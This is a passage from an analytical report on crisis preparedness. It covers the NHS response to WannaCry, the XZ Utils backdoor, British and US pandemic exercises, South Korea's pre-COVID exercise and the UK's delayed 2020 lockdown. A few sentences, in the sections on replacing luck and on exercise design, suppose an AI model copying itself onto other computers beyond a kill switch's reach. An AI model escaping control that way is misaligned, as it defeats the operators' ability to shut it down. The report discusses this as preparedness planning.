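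The Department of Health had a response plan that assigned roles, but had never tested it locally. On the day of the attack, trusts called a mix of the police, NHS England and NHS Digital. NHS England's emergency team first heard of the attack at 1:06 p.m. and declared a major incident at 4 p.m. NHS England didn't decide to lead the response until 6:45 p.m., after Hutchins, by his own account, had registered the domain. Many trusts had no working email, so staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. NHS England's technology team had no on-call rota, and its staff came in voluntarily.

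### A network or a stroke of luck

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London policy institute, present WannaCry as an encouraging example of a "networked" crisis response. They write that private companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led at first, and that the centre's technical credibility allowed it to coordinate people it did not command. Informal contacts may have made the response faster, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber crises. The researchers also call the crisis avoidable and say it produced little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction.

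Hutchins's account partly supports this. The Centre's threat-sharing programme alerted him, and the Centre made sure nobody mistook his servers for the criminals'. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that luck played little part in the discovery, because researchers register domains that malware contacts so often that somebody was bound to register this one.

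The network reached the hospitals much less well. The auditors reported good results from staff using their own phones, but otherwise found "problems with communications" and confusion about who was in charge. Wilkinson and colleagues nevertheless cite the audit when they call the sharing of information agile and effective. The 46 uninfected trusts needed simple advice within hours, and the experts who understood the worm had no rehearsed way of giving it to them.

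Luck also limited the damage. NHS England believes that 29 of the 34 infected trusts were in two regions, the North and the Midlands and East, because the worm reached those regions early in the day. Computers at a further 21 trusts contacted the domain without locking anyone out. Security staff may have made some of these contacts, but others probably came from infected machines that the switch had disarmed. Without the switch, the number of trusts locked out could have risen from 34 to as many as 55, and could have gone higher if the worm had kept spreading. The attack also came on a Friday, and most GP practices close at weekends. By Sunday evening, 44% of practices had installed the patches they needed.

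The research community made it very likely that someone would register the domain quickly, but registering it stopped the worm only because of a design choice by the attackers. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, called the attack "relatively unsophisticated" in a statement reproduced in *NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Against a better-made worm, the NHS would have had to rely on a plan it had never rehearsed.

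### XZ Utils, 2024

Luck can also decide whether anyone notices an attack. In early 2024 someone hid a backdoor, a secret way into a system, in two releases of XZ Utils, a set of free data compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. The engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on his test systems were slightly slow and used too much processing power, and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He traced the cause over some weeks and published it on 29 March as *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

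Part of the backdoor was in the packaged files that people downloaded but not in the public source code, so reviewers of that code could not have seen all of it. Freund thought the developer who had made the changes was probably involved. The affected releases had mostly reached very new or continually updated versions of Linux, according to the news site Linux Compatible. If the backdoor had used less processing power, it might have spread to many more systems before anyone investigated.

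As with WannaCry, skill and openness mattered too. Freund could trace a small oddity to its source because the software was open to inspection. Three hours after his announcement, Delalande (2024) replied on the same mailing list to ask for extra scrutiny of changes to the core of Linux that involved the same developer. But people hear only about the backdoors that somebody finds, so one success is little evidence of how many others went unnoticed.

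### What could replace luck

The most basic substitute is knowing which machines lack a patch and having the power to act on that knowledge. The NHS improvised the first part on 12 May, the day of the attack, when it told every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or dealt with the infection. NHS Digital later built a permanent system to collect such confirmations. But it could only advise trusts in 2017, just as CERT could only advise in 1988. Orders to patch would need exceptions, since a hospital can't update a scanner that only the supplier is allowed to modify. The hospital can still be required to disconnect the scanner from the network.

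Responders also need a way to reach people when ordinary channels fail. After the Morris worm, American agencies set up separate messaging systems in case internet email stopped working. The NHS had no official alternative to email, and would probably have discovered this in an afternoon if it had run an exercise with email switched off.

Volunteers need support if governments are going to rely on them. Members of the Conficker group recommended a paid staff of two or three, rotating duties, and an official channel, rather than personal contacts, for warning the US government. ICANN did make one improvisation permanent by creating a formal procedure for waiving its fees during an attack.

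Defenders can also search for flaws before attackers do. For this reason, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 to selected organisations that would use it to secure software. But finding a flaw is not enough if the fix isn't installed. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, and many machines still lacked it.

For AI systems, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that developers prepare shutdown procedures in advance and that public AI institutes have a formal role in a crisis. A company that runs a model on its own servers can build and test a kill switch, instead of hoping to find one in the code during an attack. The switch would not work on a copy that had moved to someone else's computers. Responders would have to find and remove such copies machine by machine, which the Conficker volunteers were unable to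 do with that worm.

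## Pandemic exercises and plans before COVID-19

The NHS had never rehearsed its response to a cyberattack locally when WannaCry struck, but governments had rehearsed for epidemics before COVID-19. British officials ran many exercises between 2003 and 2018, and participants kept finding the same gaps. The United States held a very large exercise four months before the coronavirus appeared. South Korea held a small one in December 2019, the month of the first cases in Wuhan, and it is the most likely of these exercises to have changed what happened next.

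### Two British plans and the gap between them

Britain's first warning this century was SARS, a disease caused by an earlier coronavirus, which spread through several countries in 2002 and 2003. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes an exercise that officials held in June 2003, just after the first British case. Participants raised contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and the lack of a strategy for care homes. Britain had only one confirmed SARS case, but most of these issues were still relevant in 2020.

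By then Britain had two separate systems, one of them for rare and very dangerous infections. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, NHS England commissioned four centres for airborne diseases with two beds each, and local health teams had a procedure for tracing each patient's contacts. Hallett counts this as a success for small outbreaks. Public Health England, the agency responsible, considered a few hundred cases "large scale".

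The other system was for pandemics, and its only central plan was a 2011 influenza strategy. Its planning assumptions were that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die if no treatment worked, which would mean about 837,500 deaths among the 67 million people in Britain in 2020. The strategy assumed that a new virus could almost certainly not be stopped abroad or on arrival, so it aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. It called for healthy people to carry on with normal life for as long as possible and relied on people following official advice voluntarily. Officials who called Britain well prepared meant that it was ready to manage deaths on this scale, not to prevent them.

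Neither system suited COVID-19. It spread far too widely for eight beds and a handful of contact tracers, and the influenza strategy offered no method of suppressing it. Ministers effectively abandoned the strategy within weeks. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the Inquiry that it was "woefully inadequate", and that the decision to plan for deaths instead of preventing them was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. He had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months by January 2020, and Hallett holds him among those responsible for leaving it unexamined. His argument is still a good one, because a government would also have had strong reasons to try to slow a severe influenza.

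George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, offered the main defence. He said that no Western treasury he knew of had planned for a whole population staying at home for months, because nobody thought it possible until China did it. This is fairly convincing about lockdowns, but it does not explain the lack of plans for large-scale testing, tracing and quarantine, which South Korea had used in 2015 and British officials discussed in 2016.

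### Exercise Alice and Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, used a scenario involving Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a very deadly coronavirus infection that had caused an outbreak in South Korea the previous year. In the scenario, three patients arrived in hospital, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had managed to quarantine some 17,000 people. They debated whether to isolate people in hotels, whether isolation should be compulsory, and what the law allowed.

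The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign these actions but did not. It never produced the briefing paper or finished planning for quarantine. In September 2020 the department conceded in its own review that a fuller understanding of the Asian responses might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

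Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the NHS, prisons and local services took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic that would kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. Participants found that the NHS, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, and Cygnus showed how much extra support that would require. The official report concluded that Britain's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

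The design of Cygnus limited what anyone could learn from it. The scenario opened in the seventh week of the pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships of local public services that would carry out much of the response, took part. No exercise in any of the four UK nations before COVID-19 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown.

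In February 2017 Theresa May, then prime minister, discussed pandemic influenza with a committee of ministers. They agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home and look at more radical ways to control transmission. Nobody mentioned Cygnus's main conclusion. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work but left both ideas out of its plan. The committee of ministers never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Hancock said the board's existence had reassured him because it meant a structure with resources was dealing with the problem.

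The board finished some of its work, including a draft emergency bill, but 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete in June 2020. Scotland did somewhat better, with eight of the 22 incomplete when the pandemic arrived.

### Why the findings went nowhere

Hallett gives several causes of the inaction. The one witnesses mentioned most often is that, from 2018, the government moved emergency planners to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers dispute this explanation. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that planned for emergencies, paused everything except Brexit and a few essential activities. Pandemic work also stopped or slowed in Scotland and Northern Ireland. In an email, one official in Belfast described the state of the planning branch there as "dire".

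Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic, and his colleague Michael Gove agreed. Both were defending their own decisions, but the claim had some basis. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, learned more about its supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines, all of which are useful in almost any emergency. These gains did not, however, replace the work that had stopped, such as planning how care homes would cope.

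Brexit was probably not the main cause. Nobody had taken charge of the actions from Alice in 2016, well before Yellowhammer. The readiness board missed its first deadline in early 2018, months before the heaviest demands for no-deal staff, and Hallett concludes that it would not have finished on time even without those demands. The Cabinet Office had also reassigned staff for at least 32 emergencies since 2009, so a plan that required uninterrupted work was never realistic.

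She also blames bureaucracy. Officials responded to each exercise with more boards, guidance and documents, and the wording often hid how little had changed. In 2018 they agreed that the 2011 strategy needed a "refresh", which turned out to mean a minor update. Staff turnover made this worse because few people remembered what earlier exercises had found. Memories could also mislead, as when participants in Cygnus relied on their recollections of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic rather than on the written plans.

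Hallett lists secrecy more tentatively, as a possible cause. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only through another body's legal action in 2020, and did not learn of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing how important quarantine might be would have changed local planning. Private care home providers, who would have had to take patients moved out of hospitals, could not study the Cygnus findings either.

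### Crimson Contagion

From January to August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion, which ended with a four-day simulated response. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council took part. Whereas Britain's weakness was a plan with the wrong aim, the exercises showed that the United States had given HHS the job of leading the response without the means to do it.

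In the scenario, tourists caught a new influenza virus in China and carried it home by air. American doctors first detected it in Chicago, and the exercise began 47 days later. The scenario included forecasts that 110 million Americans would fall ill, 7.7 million would need hospital care and 586,000 would die.

According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), federal plans made the department the leader of the response but gave it no way to assign tasks to other departments or pay them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can do both after a hurricane, using a disaster fund. Participants did not know whether the law would let the government use that fund in a pandemic, because the statute's definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics. They also did not understand how the government could use the Defense Production Act, a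 law for directing industry, to obtain supplies.

The other large gaps were in funding and manufacturing. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as the virus was identified, mostly to secure vaccines and other medical supplies before other countries bought them. American factories could not make enough of almost anything the response would need, including N95 masks and syringes, and foreign factories would not be able to make up the shortfall.

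Smaller failures slowed the response. HHS and FEMA kept information in separate systems and sent separate briefings to the White House. States didn't know where to send requests for supplies. Schools closed at different times in different states, which confused participants.

The department told recipients to share the findings only with people who needed to know and to keep copies locked up. *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a *New York Times* investigation republished by Pulse Uganda, described an unpublished draft dated October 2019. HHS released the final version in September 2020 in response to a freedom of information request.

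It would be unfair to blame US officials for not building mask factories in the few months between August 2019 and the arrival of the virus, but the British government had more than three years after Cygnus. The American confusion over authority was an older problem. HHS designed the exercises because its responses to the 2009 pandemic, Ebola and Zika had shown that the country struggled when FEMA was not in charge, and participants in earlier exercises had been unsure about the same disaster law.

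At least one state seems to have used what it learned from Crimson Contagion. In a podcast from CNA, an American research organisation, two officials who worked on New Mexico's COVID-19 response discuss how lessons from the exercise shaped it. They are describing their own work, but it is plausible that a state health department could correct its procedures within months, while the largest federal gaps needed action from Congress.

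In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic, staff of the White House's National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, wrote a playbook of questions to ask and decisions to make at each stage of an outbreak. Trump administration officials said in 2020 that newer plans had replaced it. In 2018 the council merged its global health security directorate into one that also covered weapons proliferation. Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate, argued that this left the White House slower to respond to a pandemic. Tim Morrison, who later ran the merged office, replied that the expertise had stayed and that the merger had reduced duplication.

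The council's part in Crimson Contagion suggests the White House was still working on pandemics. But HHS could not direct other departments, so the response depended unusually heavily on a strong White House team. Cameron's worry about losing a dedicated office is therefore reasonable, even if nobody can show how much difference the office would have made.

### South Korea after MERS

After its 2015 MERS outbreak, South Korea added hospital beds and isolation rooms, some with ventilators, and organised public and private laboratories into a network that could expand testing quickly. In 2018 its disease control agency, the KCDC, formed a laboratory task force for outbreaks of unknown diseases. The task force sorted such diseases into five groups by symptoms, such as respiratory or neurological, and wrote a procedure for each. Laboratory staff would rule out known causes one after another and,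 if none matched, use genetic sequencing to identify the new one.

The task force tested this approach on 17 December 2019. According to a government document reported by The Japan Times (2020), two dozen specialists worked through a case in which a South Korean family caught pneumonia after a trip to China, where an unidentified disease had appeared, and then spread it to colleagues and medical workers. The specialists developed a step-by-step method for finding the pathogen and its origin. One of the experts involved says in *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment* (Shin) that the exercise led directly to tools that the country used within weeks.

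South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020. After a large cluster appeared in a religious group in the city of Daegu, new cases peaked at 851 on 3 March, according to Brookings (2021), and then stayed below 100 a day from mid-March to mid-August. Exemplars in Global Health, a project that studies countries with good health results, notes that South Korea did this without closing businesses or ordering people to stay at home until late 2020. It credits clear public guidelines, extensive testing and tracing, and support for people in quarantine. A third wave began in December 2020, as a tired public relaxed its distancing over the winter holidays.

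The task force had been preparing a scenario about a new coronavirus since 2018 because of MERS, so its choice of scenario was less of a coincidence than it seems. That choice also does not explain the result, since British officials had chosen a similar scenario for Exercise Alice nearly four years earlier.

The December exercise's contribution is harder to judge. The claim that it led directly to the tools comes from a participant, and the laboratories, beds and task force already existed. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, also expanded testing quickly and limited the spread early. The exercise probably let South Korea use its earlier investments a few weeks sooner, which was valuable because the virus spread so fast.

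### The ranking that put America and Britain first

The best-known measure of preparedness before the pandemic did not predict these outcomes. The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, produced with Johns Hopkins University, ranked the United States first and Britain second when it appeared in October 2019. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes how effective and trusted the government is. The assessors use publicly available information, so they could not have taken account of Cygnus's main conclusion, which the British government had not published.

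The first comparisons with pandemic outcomes reflected poorly on the preparedness scores. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, an analysis of deaths up to July 2020, found a weak positive correlation (0.31) between a country's score and its COVID-19 deaths per million, so countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

There were good reasons to distrust that result. Richer countries score higher, but they also have older populations, in which the disease kills more people, they count deaths more completely, and many of them were hit early. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, concluded that such factors largely explain the paradox. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that, among the larger European Union countries and Britain, the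 correlation between score and death rate was 0.52 early on, disappeared by the end of 2020 and had reversed to −0.55 by July 2021.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made the most ambitious correction in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, a measure that does not depend on a country testing for the virus. To allow for age, they estimated how many people in each country would have died if every age group had died at the American rate, and divided the country's excess deaths by that number. A country with 20,000 excess deaths and 10,000 expected at American rates would score 2.

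Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after. When national income was taken into account, a five-point higher score was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. Ledesma and colleagues took these results as confirmation that preparing saves lives.

That is too strong. The researchers used one institute's estimates of excess deaths, and the relationship vanished when they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They point out that these other estimates rely more on reported deaths, which could hide a real effect. But a finding that depends on the choice of estimate is not secure, and some of the researchers work for the organisation that helps produce the index. The later *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*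 reached a similar result with a different method. Before corrections for missing data and age, higher scores were associated with slightly more reported deaths 300 days into the epidemic. After the corrections, each 10% rise in the score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though this estimate was only just distinguishable from no effect.

In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher preparedness scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but mostly because advanced economies had both higher scores and fewer excess deaths than emerging ones. Within each group, the relationship was weak and usually not statistically significant. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, so preparedness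 may still have helped among similar countries. But the results suggest that the index largely measures general state capacity.

The results for the risk environment support that interpretation. Ledesma and colleagues found that it was the only category associated with fewer deaths whichever estimates they used. Jang and colleagues also found it important, along with early detection. In the 2021 edition of the index, the United States still had the highest overall score but ranked only 30th of 57 high-income countries on risk environment. It ranked 41st on age-adjusted excess deaths.

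The ranking may mainly have given Britain false comfort. Hallett observes that if anyone had asked what the country was prepared for, the only answer would have been the 2011 strategy.

### What an exercise can change

Cross-country statistics provide little evidence on whether exercises help. Ledesma and colleagues found no statistically significant link between deaths and an indicator for countries that exercise their response plans. The estimate pointed towards a benefit and was too imprecise to rule one out. The individual cases are more informative, but they are few and easy to explain with hindsight.

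The clearest difference between Alice and the South Korean exercise is who had to act afterwards. The KCDC's specialists were testing their own laboratory procedures, so they could fix any gaps they found themselves. Participants in Alice wrote recommendations for a department that never assigned anyone to carry them out. Cygnus had an oversight board, but no minister pressed it to finish, and the 2018 deadline passed without consequence.

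The comparison is a little unfair to the British exercises. Two dozen specialists can improve a testing procedure in an afternoon, but no exercise could have supplied the care workers and hospital beds that Cygnus showed to be missing. Those would have taken years of spending, and ministers would have had to cut something else or raise taxes to fund them. South Korea had already paid for much of its capacity after an outbreak that its voters remembered. Exercises are probably better at making existing capacity work than at persuading governments to buy more.

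A scenario's starting point also limits what an exercise can test. Cygnus began in week seven of its fictional pandemic, so it could only test how Britain would cope with one it had failed to stop. This suited the 2011 strategy and left its central assumption unchallenged. An AI exercise that opened with a model already running on thousands of rented computers would have the same flaw. Officials would practise the clean-up but would not learn whether they could have detected the first copy or ordered anyone to shut it down.

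Several officials concluded more broadly that Britain had relied too much on plans of any kind. Christopher Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, told the Inquiry that the department now thinks in terms of flexible capabilities that it can combine to suit whatever disease appears. This resembles the capability-based planning that Mengesha and colleagues propose for AI. But flexible capabilities can also exist only on paper, and exercises are one of the few ways to discover this before a crisis. Hallett therefore recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published plan naming who will act on each finding.

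## Slow information and late decisions in early 2020

South Korea had tests ready within weeks of the first reports from China. Most other governments received the same public warnings and took few serious measures until March. Part of the delay arose in China and at the World Health Organization (WHO), but much of it came later, from governments that already knew enough to act.

### From Wuhan to the WHO's declaration

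The new virus was spreading in Wuhan, China, by early December 2019, and perhaps in November. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises the Chinese government's account, which says that a hospital reported several cases of unexplained pneumonia to a local disease control centre on 27 December. On 31 December the city's health commission announced 27 cases on its website.

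Under the International Health Regulations, most countries must notify the WHO of a potential international threat within 24 hours of identifying it, according to *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*. Accounts differ on how the WHO learned of the outbreak. According to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*, the Chinese authorities informed it on 31 December. Channels Television's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021) gives a different account, drawn from the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of the pandemic for the WHO. In that account, the WHO's China office came across the notice on the commission's website, while another WHO team saw a media report on ProMED, a public system for sharing news of outbreaks.

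Chinese scientists isolated the virus on 7 January and published its genome within days, which let foreign laboratories start designing tests. Information about how the virus spread came more slowly. On 11 January, with just over 40 cases officially announced, an expert whom Beijing had sent to Wuhan said that the outbreak was under control. The city's health commission reported no evidence that people were infecting each other. On 21 January, the WHO said that there was at least some human-to-human transmission. It is still disputed whether Wuhan officials hid the evidence or had not looked hard enough for it, but other governments lost the same amount of time in either case.

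In its *Second report on progress* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response judged that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures "more forcefully" in January 2020. It also questioned why the WHO's emergency committee had not met before 22 January. MEAWW's *How did China and WHO fail to control Covid-19?* quotes these passages.

On 30 January the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, the strongest alert it could then issue. In its final report, the Panel found the alert system "too slow—and too meek" and the declaration too late, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. An earlier declaration might not have helped much, because few governments reacted to the January one. The Panel called February 2020 a "lost month" in which countries failed to heed the alarm, according to Medical Xpress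 (2021). The WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. By 23 March, 174 countries, territories and areas had imposed travel restrictions, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*.

### What a week's delay costs

If cases in an uncontrolled epidemic double every T days, a government that delays its measures by d days faces 2^(d/T) times as many cases when it acts. With a doubling time of 3.5 days, a 7-day delay means four times as many cases.

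The effect of a week's delay is sensitive to the doubling time. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that in retrospect Britain's doubling time in mid-March 2020 was between 3.7 and 4.2 days. At that rate, a week's delay multiplied infections by 3.2 to 3.7. With a doubling time of 5.5 days, the factor would have been 2.4.

When cases quadruple every week, losing a week makes the eventual epidemic four times as large if every later step also slips by a week. This is as true at 100 cases, when the lost week adds only 300 more, as it is later on.

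Deaths also show officials only how far an epidemic had spread weeks earlier. Suppose that 1% of infected people die, three weeks after infection. One death then implies that about 100 people were infected three weeks ago. If infections double every 3.5 days, they have since doubled six times, to about 6,400. England's first COVID-19 death came on 5 March, and the government ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

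### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its second report, on political decisions during the pandemic, in November 2025. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on its findings, Hallett described the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late" and, like the Panel, called February a lost month. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if they or someone in their household fell ill, and to keep their distance from others. Hallett found that if this advice had come sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. She concluded that by 23 March ministers had no choice but to impose it, but only because they had failed to act earlier. She also held that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and that this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by about 23,000, or 48%.

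That number came from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. The model splits the population of each of England's seven NHS regions by age and stage of infection, and tracks care homes and hospitals separately. The researchers estimated the transmission rates that best reproduced recorded deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and antibody surveys. They let the trend in transmission change only on dates when policy changed. Then they reran the model with the measures introduced a week earlier.

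In the rerun with lockdown a week earlier, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% interval of 15,900 to 38,400, so the number avoided could plausibly be anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000. Locking down a week later than the actual date raised deaths to 132,800. The earlier-lockdown rerun in effect assumes that people would have cut their contacts just as sharply a week earlier, when far fewer had died. It also stops on 1 July, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had come earlier too.

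*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a simpler model that shifted the observed growth in cases. It estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 74% and acting two weeks earlier by 93%, close to the 75% and 94% that the formula gives when T is 3.5. Acting a week earlier would also have avoided about 34,000 deaths and reduced the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Two reasonable models of acting a week earlier differ by 11,000 deaths, though both find a large benefit.

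In its executive summary, the Inquiry said that modelling had "established" the figure of 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics regulator, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this overstated the figure's certainty. The regulator had also confirmed with Ferguson, one of the model's authors, that the model moved both the advice of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier, whereas the summary had presented the figure as the effect of moving the lockdown alone. Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was "too definitive", but that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard.

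Given the regulator's correction, the figure is evidence for starting all the measures earlier, but it cannot show how many lives a compulsory lockdown on 16 March would have saved on its own.

Other critics, including Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, argue that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact, according to Johnston (2026) in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found lockdowns cut deaths by only about 3%, and another study that found no gain from locking down earlier. Such studies usually compare places with strict rules to places with looser ones. If many people stay at home without an order, the difference in deaths will be small even when staying at home saves many lives. These studies are therefore stronger evidence against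 compulsion than against early action.

### Infections that nobody had counted

Some information ministers needed in February did not exist. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* explains that Britain had too little testing and surveillance to know how far the virus had spread, partly because it lacked test kits and laboratories. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had estimated. Regulators in 2008 similarly lacked information about firms outside ordinary banking.

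No one could have fixed this in a few days, but officials could at least have recognized that a low case count did not mean few infections. Britain's health department made this mistake more likely by misleadingly assuring ministers that the country was well prepared.

### Figures that reached ministers late

Other figures existed but took weeks to reach decision-makers. Ferguson's group published its first estimate of how many infected people would die on 11 February, but the government's modelling committee did not include such estimates in its agreed statement until after 1 March. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the committee and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers, had waited for comparable estimates from several independent groups.

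Ferguson was defending his own group's work. The committee also had reason to be cautious, because a single mistaken estimate could have set off drastic measures. But it could have passed on a provisional estimate, with the uncertainty stated, while it waited for others. At a doubling time of about four days, infections would have grown more than 25-fold in the 19 days from 11 February to 1 March.

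Hospital figures also lagged. Counting intensive care patients doesn't require mass testing, so the counts could have shown how fast the epidemic was growing. On 18 March, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, sent the prime minister a paper on London, which a UK Covid-19 Inquiry document (2023) summarises. The paper assumed that numbers were doubling every five to six days. London had 800 intensive care beds and a little over 100 patients in them, so the beds would run out after about three doublings, which the paper estimated would take 15 days. Five days later, according to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days. At that rate, three doublings take 9 to 12 days.

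Early counts are noisy, so slow reporting may explain only part of the error in the estimated doubling time. The paper was alarming even though its estimate was too long, and it is unclear whether a better figure would have brought the lockdown forward. By mid-March, though, a two-day error in the doubling time meant London had most of a week less to prepare.

### Warnings with no trigger

The clearest failure involved information that ministers already had. On 2 March the modelling committee told the government that, without restrictions, up to four-fifths of the population could be infected and one in a hundred of them might die. Reuters calculated that this meant more than 500,000 deaths, in an investigation Dawn published as *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus*. On 3 March Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told a press conference that the country remained "extremely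 well prepared". Whitty mentioned the projection there but called any total "largely speculative", according to The Business Standard's *Johnson listened to his scientists but was slow to sound the alarm*.

On 12 March the government asked people with a new cough or fever to isolate, and on 16 March it advised everyone to reduce contact. At Ferguson's doubling times, infections would have grown 10- to 14-fold in the two weeks after the committee's warning. No rule tied a particular measure to a projection of that size or to any other figure, so ministers had to decide from scratch how to respond.

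The way ministers and advisers worked together made this harder. Hallett found that the government had not given SAGE clear objectives, while ministers kept repeating that they were "following the science". This implied that the scientists had chosen the policy, which was not their role. In effect, nobody had the job of saying when to act. The government's emergency committee, COBR, did not do this either. A witness from NHS England told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that COBR's meetings were too large for substantial discussion and that some departments did not send a minister.

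Better data alone evidently did not produce faster decisions in autumn 2020, which suggests that governments also lacked triggers for action. Testing was much better by then and a second wave was widely expected, yet ministers in England did not impose a short lockdown in late September or early October, when Hallett thinks it might have worked. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not begin its two-week lockdown until 23 October. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, and its cases grew more slowly.

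Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, therefore wants future plans to identify the necessary data in advance and to treat a pathogen's characteristics as "key triggers for action". A trigger based on deaths would start an action about three weeks too late, while one based on early reports of unusual illness would often start it unnecessarily. Wasil and colleagues' proposed hotline for AI companies' employees would have the same problem. It could bring a warning to the right official within an hour, but someone would still need to have decided beforehand which warnings justify which action.

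### The price of a false alarm

Officials had reasons to hesitate. Jeremy Farrar, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, recalls earlier outbreaks in an account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. SARS killed 774 people and was over in six months, but cost an estimated $40 billion. The bird flu in Vietnam the next year killed about 60% of those infected but caused few more than 100 cases. Farrar takes these outbreaks as warnings of what was coming, but a minister could as easily have concluded from them that frightening new diseases tend to fade.

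Acting on such alarms can also damage a government's reputation. After the 2009 influenza pandemic turned out to be mild, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger and governments of wasting money on vaccines that few people wanted. If people stop believing the warnings, fewer will comply next time.

Sensible early action will often look like a mistake. Suppose a measure causes a loss of 1 unit if the threat fades, and waiting causes a loss 9 units larger than acting now if the threat is real. Acting now is better whenever the chance of a real threat is above 1 in 10. A government that acted right at that threshold would act unnecessarily nine times out of ten. Nobody in January 2020 could have put reliable numbers into this calculation, but the loss from waiting grew every few days as cases doubled.

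The calculation gives a different threshold of evidence for each measure. Hallett stresses that closing schools and businesses does great harm, so those measures need strong evidence. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told the Inquiry that restrictions must come "earlier than you would like", but a restriction on the whole country in early February would have been very hard to justify. The fear of a false alarm does not excuse the failure to prepare, though. None of the four governments had a plan for imposing or ending a lockdown, and drafting such plans in February would have wasted little effort if the virus had faded.

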